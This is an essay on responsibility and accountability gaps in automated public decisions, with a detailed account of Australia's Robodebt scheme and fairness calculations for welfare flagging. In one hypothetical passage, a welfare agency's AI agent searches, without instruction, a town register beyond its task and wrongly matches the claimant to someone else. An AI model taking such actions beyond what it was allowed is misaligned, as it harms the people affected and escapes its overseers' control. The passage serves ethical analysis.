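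A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor who relies on a deep learning system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, and the system's designers may be unable to explain it either. This kind of accountability need not involve blame. People often ask friends and colleagues why they did something, and being able to answer is part of understanding one's own actions.

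A public accountability gap arises when public officials cannot explain their actions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. The states had handed part of a public function to companies that were not accountable to voters.

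The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people do not recognise these duties, like the manager of a technology company who sincerely believes that its products benefit the public and that protecting privacy is somebody else's job. Others recognise them but lack the training or strength of character to act on them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the laws of war but use a new weapon illegally because they have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

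One gap can exist without another. If the manager in the example pipeline was careless, there is somebody to blame, but the agency may still be unable to explain the cleaner's score to her or to a court. If the agency took every reasonable precaution, it might be able to explain the whole process even though nobody is to blame. Most objections to the responsibility gap concern blame and don't address the need for an explanation.

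### The choice to use the system

Many people first respond to Matthias that somebody chose to use the machine. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but is to blame for deciding to drink and drive. Likewise, an agency that knows it cannot predict how its system will behave, and uses it on a million people anyway, has already done something wrong. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings.

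Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a more exact version of the objection. He says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

1. If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who tells a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether anyone there is at risk of being bombed, even though the commander does not control whether it bombs a particular group of surrendering soldiers. In similar situations, the drone might have attacked other targets or none. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and operates a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would say that the killer's lack of control over which victim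 dies leaves a gap in responsibility.

The argument is even stronger when a system makes thousands of decisions. Suppose each flag in the example pipeline has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that 20 flags are all correct is 0.7^20, which is less than one in a thousand. With 20,000 flags, some will almost certainly be wrong. A single drone mission may well harm no one it shouldn't, but the manager who sets the threshold can be sure that the agency will accuse innocent people.

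Unlike the commander, the killer means harm. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, in which the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. This verdict is sensible, and it also limits the objection. Suppose the pipeline wrongly flags fewer people than the caseworkers used to, and the agency tested it thoroughly. Then the agency did nothing wrong in adopting it, and the cleaner can't trace her letter to an earlier fault. The choice to deploy a system is a good reason to blame an agency that was careless, but if it was careful, there may be nobody to blame, even though someone still has to justify the risk.

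### Blaming the organisation or the machine

The cleaner may blame the agency without caring which employee was at fault, and there is a good case that she is right. The agency has knowledge that no single employee has. Its engineers know how often names fail to match, its complaints staff know who has objected, and its managers know why they chose the threshold. It can also change its procedures, apologise and pay compensation, even after everyone who built the system has left. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that certain groups can be responsible in their own right. If they are correct, it can be fair to blame the agency even when no individual deserves blame.

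Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see bureaucracies and companies more as an older source of the same problem than as a solution. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is to blame for it, with or without AI. Punishing an agency is also difficult in practice, because taxpayers, some of whom are claimants, fund any fine. An organisation is well placed to explain and compensate, so the objection addresses much of what the cleaner needs. It works less well for blame, because the people who made the choices may not be affected when the agency is punished.

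Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include AI systems, since people can sanction and correct these systems to make them do better in future. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that AI necessarily leads to a responsibility gap, but it rules out blaming machines for now, because blame makes sense only if it can affect its target. It leaves open whether machines could be blamed in the more distant future. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that did exactly what the old cells did, it is not obvious that the person would stop feeling pain, so it may be hasty to assume that nothing made of chips could ever feel it.

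If the agency fixes its name-matching script, other cleaners won't get the same letter. But a person would still have to apologise to the woman the script harmed and tell her why anyone thought the risk acceptable.

### Whether a gap would matter

Cases in which nobody is to blame, if they exist, may be no worse than ordinary accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. People accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept autonomous systems that reduce overall risk, minimize the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as technically feasible. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, likewise challenges those who worry about such gaps to explain what the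 problem is. Himmelreich has doubts too, partly because his definition of a gap would also cover harm done by animals, which few people find philosophically troubling.

A comparison with the old caseworkers supports this view. Under Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A caseworker who read the cleaner's file carefully and still suspected her by mistake would not have deserved blame, so there is no responsibility gap when a pipeline makes the same mistake. But the cleaner no longer has anyone she can ask for reasons, which is a gap in accountability.

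Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that calling something a gap in responsibility means that something is missing which ought to be there, so such a gap is a problem by definition. This may be right about the words, but Königs could describe the same cases as harms for which nobody is responsible and ask again why they are a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a more substantial reply. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is still disputed. An agency therefore can't show that a harm was an accident just by saying that it took reasonable care.

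Repetition also weakens the comparison with accidents. The first time an unexpected data error produces a wrong flag, the agency may have a good excuse. After a few hundred people have complained about the same error, the agency knows about it and is to blame if it keeps sending the letters.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss, and whoever makes the choice has to live with it. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. If a machine makes it instead, the doctor may escape that burden without passing it to anyone else.

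This idea is appealing when harm is unavoidable and people have agreed on the criteria in advance, but it does little to excuse a wrong flag. Nothing forced the agency to accuse the cleaner, because it could have had someone read her claim before writing to her. Officials who feel no burden may also be less inclined to look for mistakes, since some of the discomfort that a machine would remove is what makes a conscientious caseworker check a file again.

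### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, the difficulty is usually that too many people are responsible. They have what he calls strict moral answerability, which applies to anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite having taken every precaution. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

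Kiener extends this to cases in which several people contribute. In one, an engineer named Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Both owe the victims an answer, and having more contributors does not reduce each person's responsibility. By this standard, the engineer, the data scientist and the manager in the example pipeline would each owe the cleaner an explanation.

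Most philosophers who write about answerability would disagree, since they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, but admits that his argument is not conclusive. One could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility. Kiener's view is also compatible with much of what Matthias said, because he argues that somebody must answer for a harm, not that anybody is to blame for it.

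If many people are responsible, the cleaner's difficulty may be finding out who they are. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates this from a true responsibility gap with the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Somebody is to blame for dropping it, but that person is long gone. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, investigators found that doors had been left open, that nobody had checked them and that the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each was responsible for. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". It seems wise to keep questions of knowledge and control apart, because they need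 different remedies. Better records would help the cleaner find the person who set the threshold, but they would not give the mailing clerk any power to stop her letter.

AI agents, which choose and carry out steps towards a goal, fit Matthias's second premise better than a fixed scoring formula does. He was already concerned in 2004 about software agents that act where their makers cannot observe them, so that a fault may be found only much later. Suppose the welfare agency lets an agent decide which records to consult. Without being told to, it searches the register of a town where the cleaner has never lived and finds someone with the same name. The manager who deployed the agent still controlled the risk, in Himmelreich's terms, and the developers and the manager both owe the cleaner an answer, in Kiener's. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on whether they had reason to expect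 such searches and could have limited the agent's access.

### Faultless responsibility

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) accepts that some harms are no one's fault and proposes to assign responsibility for them anyway. He focuses on what he calls distributed moral actions, in which many morally neutral actions combine to do good or evil.

He thinks ethics has neglected these because it concentrates on intentions, which do not combine the way causes do. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. In the example pipeline, the engineer meant to match names quickly and the manager meant to reduce a backlog, but together they caused a letter that neither wanted.

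Floridi therefore begins with the harm and works backwards. Ethics, he writes, can focus on the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and he chooses the cooked. He treats the people and programs involved as nodes in a network, and borrows a method for training artificial neural networks called back propagation. In training, the method measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and passes the error back through the network, so that each connection can change in a way that reduces it. The moral version has five steps:

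1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in that network as equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

Laws, codes of conduct and incentives play the same role here as adjusting the connections in a neural network. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it had no part in the harm. The third step resembles strict liability, under which the law can make people pay for damage without proof that they were careless. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule beforehand, and to know that everyone else knows it, so that they restrain themselves and each other.

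He illustrates the idea with two Dutch court cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three members of such a group fully responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because each could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, since it would have been much harder for the others to move.

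Floridi admits that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for what they neither intended nor could prevent, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks, the rule is fairer because people knew it in advance. He also points out that the public already blames ministers and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, and regards his proposal as a refinement of that practice. The rule could also make people too cautious. A careful cyclist, for example, might stop riding beside anyone. Floridi suggests giving people incentives to take reasonable risks and, in some circumstances, making their responsibility proportional to their ability to avoid the harm.

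It is doubtful whether this is still moral responsibility. Floridi describes the agents as open to praise and blame, but he also says the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish people for it. That makes his proposal closer to liability, or to a shared duty to put things right. It is a sensible response to a responsibility gap, but it doesn't show that there was never a gap. Someone could agree with Matthias that nobody deserves blame for the cleaner's letter, and with Floridi that everyone who contributed should help prevent another.

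The Dutch cases also depend on the conditions the proposal was meant to avoid. The court held the cyclists responsible because each of them could have dropped back, and excused the owners of three of the boats because they could do so little. Announcing the rule in advance gives people knowledge they would otherwise lack. In the example pipeline, it would be reasonable to hold the engineer, the analyst and the manager all responsible for wrong flags if the agency told them so at the start and gave each of them the power to stop a batch of letters. It would be less reasonable to include the mailing clerk, who has no such power and is more like the owner of a boat that was already moored.

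## How accountability is lost or falls on the wrong person

Even if everyone agreed that the manager who set the threshold in the example pipeline was to blame for the cleaner's letter, the manager might never have to explain that choice, because people are accountable only if somebody can make them answer. People can also be accountable without being to blame. For example, a minister may have to answer in parliament for a clerk's mistake that no minister could have prevented.

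### The parts of accountability

Accountability requires a person who answers for a decision, a person or body that can question them, information about what happened, and consequences if the answer is poor. When the welfare agency worked by hand, a claimant could easily find all four. A caseworker had signed the letter, a superior or a tribunal could ask them to explain the decision, and the file held the evidence. The superior could reverse the decision or discipline the caseworker.

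Automation can remove any of these parts. If a letter has no name or telephone number, the cleaner has nobody to ask. A tribunal may still hear her appeal, but it judges only her case, so it may cancel her debt without learning that the name-matching script has produced hundreds of others. Information is unavailable if nobody records which data and which version of the formula produced a score, or if a supplier keeps the formula secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Consequences become weak when the agency's only duty is to correct the record, because it can withdraw a wrong flag without whoever chose the threshold ever hearing about it.

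An agency can automate decisions and remain accountable for them. Software can log its steps more completely than a caseworker's notes did, and a tribunal with access to the log could find every claim that the same faulty script had affected. But the people who decide whether to keep the log and let outsiders read it are often the ones who would have to answer for the errors it reveals.

### Many hands

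Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many contributors. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses within two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the manufacturer tested it too little, the interface was confusing, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

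When many people contribute to an automated system, assigning blame fairly is harder than securing accountability. Fair blame requires working out how much each person contributed, but an organisation can name one person in advance to answer for the whole system, regardless of their own contribution. This works only if that person can get information from everyone else and has the authority to make changes; otherwise, the organisation has done little more than choose someone to blame.

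### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on someone who had little control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted. The accident was easy to describe as operator error, although the control room gave the operators a misleading picture of the reactor.

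Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had seldom flown by hand at that altitude, and they suddenly had to do so in a storm.

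MIT Technology Review draws a parallel with the Uber test car that was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and decided not to charge the company.

These cases show that the nearest person can be blamed, but they can't show how common this is, because Elish chose them to illustrate the pattern. The operators also contributed to what happened, and the Uber driver's job was to watch the road. People who are partly at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. This is harder to establish than innocence, because there is no agreed way to measure blame or control.

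The welfare agency could create a moral crumple zone by giving an investigator, say, two minutes to approve each flagged claim. That is too short to check an income history, but the investigator's signature would give the agency someone to name when a claimant complained. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that an organisation can keep accountability in name after removing the practical conditions for judgement. Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can shield agencies and vendors from accountability.

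### How Robodebt produced debts

Robodebt shows how accountability can fail even when a system is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. It averaged income over 26 fortnights, which turned irregular earnings into apparent debts. In an example with invented rules, the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, the first 100 dollars of earnings don't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses her job, and receives the full benefit for the remaining 16. Averaging treats her as if she earned 500 dollars in every fortnight, which would have entitled her to only 300 dollars in benefits each time, so she appears to owe 3,200 dollars.

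| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | 1,300 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | 0 | 500 dollars |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 dollars | 300 dollars |
| Benefit due over 16 fortnights | 8,000 dollars | 4,800 dollars |

She received 8,000 dollars and was entitled to all of it, but income averaging makes it look as if she owes 3,200 dollars. The calculation would have been right if she had earned a steady 500 dollars throughout the year. But the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

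The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had reason to know this before it began. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The missing checks and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged a recipient's income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result would be reliable. A 2004 protocol on matching welfare and tax records also provided for staff to review discrepancies by hand. Under Robodebt, the department stopped these reviews and sent the recipient a letter instead.

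The letter also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. Previously, officials had no sound basis for claiming a debt if they could not establish what someone had earned, but under Robodebt missing evidence counted against the recipient. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the Royal Commission criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of expecting people to establish their earnings from up to five years earlier when nobody had warned them that they might need to. The department could have used its legal powers to obtain the pay records itself.

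Most recipients in the 2015 pilots had not responded, so the department also had reason to expect that it would decide many cases without hearing from the person concerned. Private debt collectors working on commission then pursued people for the money. According to Federal Court figures in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*, the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

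Restoring a human step did not end the unlawful averaging. In 2017, after months of public criticism, the minister Alan Tudge required staff to complete a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. In each of the next three financial years, about 52% to 66% of debts still relied on averaging. Staff could help recipients enter better information, but if none arrived, they applied the same unlawful method.

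### How officials avoided having to answer

Officials kept information from the people whose job was to question them. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, removed the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed", and the committee approved it.

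The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet their concerns. The head of Social Services then signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, without checking whether it was. The Ombudsman gave this letter substantial weight, and both departments cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. A later minister, Michael Keenan, also relied on the report. Accountability can fail in this way when many people are involved. Each person trusted an assurance from somebody else, and the chain of assurances led back to a department that already held contrary legal advice.

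Recipients who appealed could win without changing the outcome for anyone else. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. An appeal would have drawn attention to the point, but the department did not file one. It also failed to tell other tribunal members about the ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most recipients and their lawyers could not find out about it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days. The Royal Commission concluded that the government had tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

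The scheme stopped using averaging only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that the practice was unlawful. Even this opinion took more than a month to reach the responsible minister.

### What the Royal Commission found about those in charge

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and assigned fault to named people. It found that Withnell had acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that Campbell had stopped officials from completing legal advice in 2017 because she was concerned the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful.

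The commission's findings about ministers varied. Scott Morrison, later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister. He had received a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation, and the commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why that need had disappeared. It found that Tudge had abused his power by releasing information about recipients to the media to discourage criticism. It also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited figures on debt accuracy that he knew could not be right. But it accepted that Marise Payne, the scheme's first human services minister, had been entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

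The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme succeeded where the Ombudsman had failed partly because it demanded so much evidence. The government produced more than 958,000 documents in response to the Commission's notices, according to an account of the inquiry. Most of the relevant information had already existed before the Commission asked for it.

### Misconduct findings and compensation

Later investigations applied different standards to some of the same people. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a Public Service Commission taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that her department sought legal advice.

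The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission. After complaints, an inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a new decision-maker reopened the matter. In March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet committee approved the scheme, the anti-corruption commission found that two officials, Withnell and Serena Wilson, who was a senior official at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. ACOSS (2026), the national council of Australian welfare organisations, said the findings would be devastating for those the scheme had harmed.

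An official can break a code of conduct, or fail to ask an obvious question, without being corrupt, so the results are less contradictory than they look. They also show how weak the consequences can be by the time someone establishes the facts. Some officials had already left the public service, so the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the law allow disciplinary declarations against former employees and agency heads.

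The government cancelled or refunded the unlawful debts, and a class action brought recipients about 112 million dollars more in 2022. The claimants' lawyers later appealed against that settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one worth an additional 475 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of 3,800 dollars each, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Payments to people who choose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Taxpayers will bear the cost. The scheme was supposed to save 4.77 billion dollars, but the Royal Commission estimated that it saved 406 million and cost 971 million.

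### What a simple rule implies for claims about AI

Matthias wrote about machines that learn, but Robodebt did not use one. Officials had a legal warning and an analysis of the errors before the scheme began, and ministers could order an end to averaging, as one eventually did. Several people therefore had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires, but for more than four years none of them had to answer for it.

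This counts against the claim that accountability fails mainly because AI is unpredictable or hard to understand. A welfare agency could replace an opaque model with a formula that anyone can follow and still hide the legal advice about it. Many of the Royal Commission's remedies therefore concern institutions. They include a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, the publication of important tribunal decisions, and a body with the power to audit automated systems. The Commission also wanted agencies to release their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, which would help only if somebody with authority acted on their findings.

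The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor" in the harm. But the first phase of the scheme, from July 2015, was manual, and it also greatly increased the use of averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She warned her managers in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, but the scheme continued. Most plausibly, the institutions produced and protected the unlawful rule, while automation applied it to far more people and left fewer officials able to notice the results.

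The idea of a moral crumple zone also explains less here than in the accidents Elish describes. Front-line staff dealt with distressed callers and had little control over the scheme, but investigators eventually examined people much more senior. Recipients were more like the operators in those accidents, because the scheme made them the last people who could catch an error and charged them for any they missed.

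A machine-learning system could make some of these failures harder to expose. Recipients could disprove a Robodebt with old payslips, and a tribunal member could explain in a few pages why the method was wrong. But a person given a risk score of 0.8 could not use a payslip to prove that it should have been 0.3. Finding a fault in the scoring would require comparing thousands of cases, which usually only the agency has. The Royal Commission warned that more complex AI would make it harder to work out where and how a failure had arisen. Robodebt may have become the best-known case of its kind partly because its error was easy to prove, so it gives little indication of how many failures in more complex systems have gone unnoticed.

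## Whether automated decisions are less fair

Robodebt applied the same income averaging to everyone, which was consistent but unfair to people with irregular earnings. Removing people from a decision can therefore improve one kind of fairness, such as consistency, and damage another, so testing Floridi and Taddeo's worry about fairness requires specifying which kind.

### Four meanings of fairness

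An agency treats like cases alike if claimants in the same circumstances get the same result. Software does this well because it gives the same score to the same entries, whereas a Dutch student's grant could once depend on whether the head of department had seen the student arrive by car. But somebody still has to decide which circumstances count as the same. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites evidence that tools which ignore sex can overestimate how often women will reoffend. Such a tool is consistent, but it can treat men and women alike when their risk of reoffending differs.

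Attention to the individual case means considering what is particular to one claimant, including facts that aren't on any form. A caseworker who phoned the cleaner in the example pipeline would have learned within a minute that her two jobs were one job recorded under two spellings. The pipeline can't learn this because it considers the same fixed list of facts about everyone. That fixed list also makes it consistent, so removing people often improves consistency while reducing attention to the individual case.

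Fairness can also mean that a system makes mistakes equally often about different groups, such as men and women or citizens and migrants. Or it can refer to the procedure, which is fair if claimants know what the agency suspects, can contest it before the agency acts, and deal with an official who follows published rules and has nothing to gain from the result. A fair procedure can still lead to a wrong decision. If an agency cuts a payment that really was too high without asking the claimant anything, the decision is right but the procedure was unfair.

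The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, which are about how someone fared relative to other people, from non-comparative ones. Complaints about inconsistency or unequal error rates are comparative, while the cleaner's complaint that nobody read her claim is non-comparative because it would still hold if nobody had read anyone else's.

### How many flags are wrong

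In the example pipeline, 30% of the flags were wrong, so most people who received a letter had been overpaid. That changes if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the one million claims are in error, and the system catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in error | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims in order | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
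| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 86% of the people flagged (49,500 of 57,500) did nothing wrong. A manager could still truthfully report that the system finds four in five errors and leaves 95% of honest claimants alone. Honest claimants outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is a large number of people. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of claims, compared with nearly 95% for this one.

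Half the flags would be right if the wrong-flag rate fell from 5% to about 0.8% and the system still caught 8,000 errors. The agency can also change what happens after a flag. A wrong flag does little harm if an investigator spends five minutes on the claim before anyone writes to the claimant, but much more if it triggers a demand for proof of income.

The total also doesn't show who receives the wrong flags. Suppose that one fifth of claimants have a wrong-flag rate of 9% and the rest have a rate of 4%, and that 1% of claims in both groups contain errors. The smaller group has 198,000 correct claims, which produce 17,820 wrong flags. The larger group has 792,000, which produce 31,680. The total is still 49,500, but one fifth of claimants now receive 36% of the wrong flags. An honest claimant in that group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one outside it, and a manager who watches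 only the overall rate will see no change. This can happen even if the formula contains no facts about group membership. If the name-matching script fails mostly on short contracts with small employers, its mistakes will mostly affect the people who tend to have such contracts.

### Measures of group fairness that conflict

Giving both groups the same wrong-flag rate removes that inequality but can create another. Suppose 2% of the smaller group's claims and 0.75% of the larger group's are in error, again making 10,000 erroneous claims in total. The system catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in each group. In the smaller group, 3,200 of 13,000 flags are right, or about 25%. In the larger group, 4,800 of 44,500 are right, or about 11%. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of an error in the larger group, although it would look the same to an investigator.

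The conflict is general. If *p* is the share of a group's claims that are in error, *c* the share of errors the system catches and *w* its wrong-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

*cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose errors are more common in one group's cases than in another's. If a system catches the same share of errors in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of error-free cases, the share of its flags that are wrong will differ between the groups. Any system that makes some wrong flags must therefore treat the groups unequally on at least one of these measures, unless errors are equally common in both.

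*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) argues that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for every group, and treats other concerns as matters of distributive justice. This is a natural standard for investigators, who want a flag to mean the same thing whoever is flagged. Honest claimants have more reason to care how likely they are to be flagged at all, which depends on the wrong-flag rate.

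Equal error rates can also conflict with treating like cases alike. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) showed, for risk scores in criminal courts, that the best way to satisfy several definitions of group fairness is to set a different threshold for each race. Two defendants with the same score might then receive different decisions. A welfare agency that equalised its wrong-flag rates this way would have to explain to some claimants why they were flagged when others with the same score were not.

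### The case for automation

These calculations don't measure whether people would do better. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that a system's harms depend on the organisation that uses it.

Human decisions are often inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges' decisions, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. People also don't reliably consider each case individually. Judges who set bail said they considered a defendant's charges, record, job and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple two-factor rule best described how about three quarters of the participants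 decided.

The best-known argument for using algorithms in these decisions comes from a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Bail suited their purpose because the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested, so the algorithm and the judges had the same aim. The main difficulty was that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, they relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to judges of different severity, which meant that lenient judges released people similar to those whom strict judges jailed.

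Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people from every level of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, and could also reduce racial disparities. A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, which suggests that the judges' decisions contained useful knowledge but also a lot of noise.

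These were simulations with a purpose-built algorithm, whereas most risk tools in use are simple point scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than judges imposed it. The evidence supports automating some decisions with some systems, but it does not justify removing judges in general.

Evidence from pretrial detention counts against assuming that people treat groups fairly. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimated that judges wrongly detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants. The figures depend on a statistical model, since they concern what detained people would have done if released, but the gap is wide enough that a biased algorithm might still be an improvement.

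### What officials do with scores

In practice, agencies usually give officials a score and leave the decision to them. This can widen a gap between groups, as it did in Kentucky. From March 2011, the state scored defendants on twelve questions (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges learned the category but not the exact score.

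In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require low-risk or moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail before trial, but judges could still require it. About 90% of cases fell into those two risk categories, but just before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of them.

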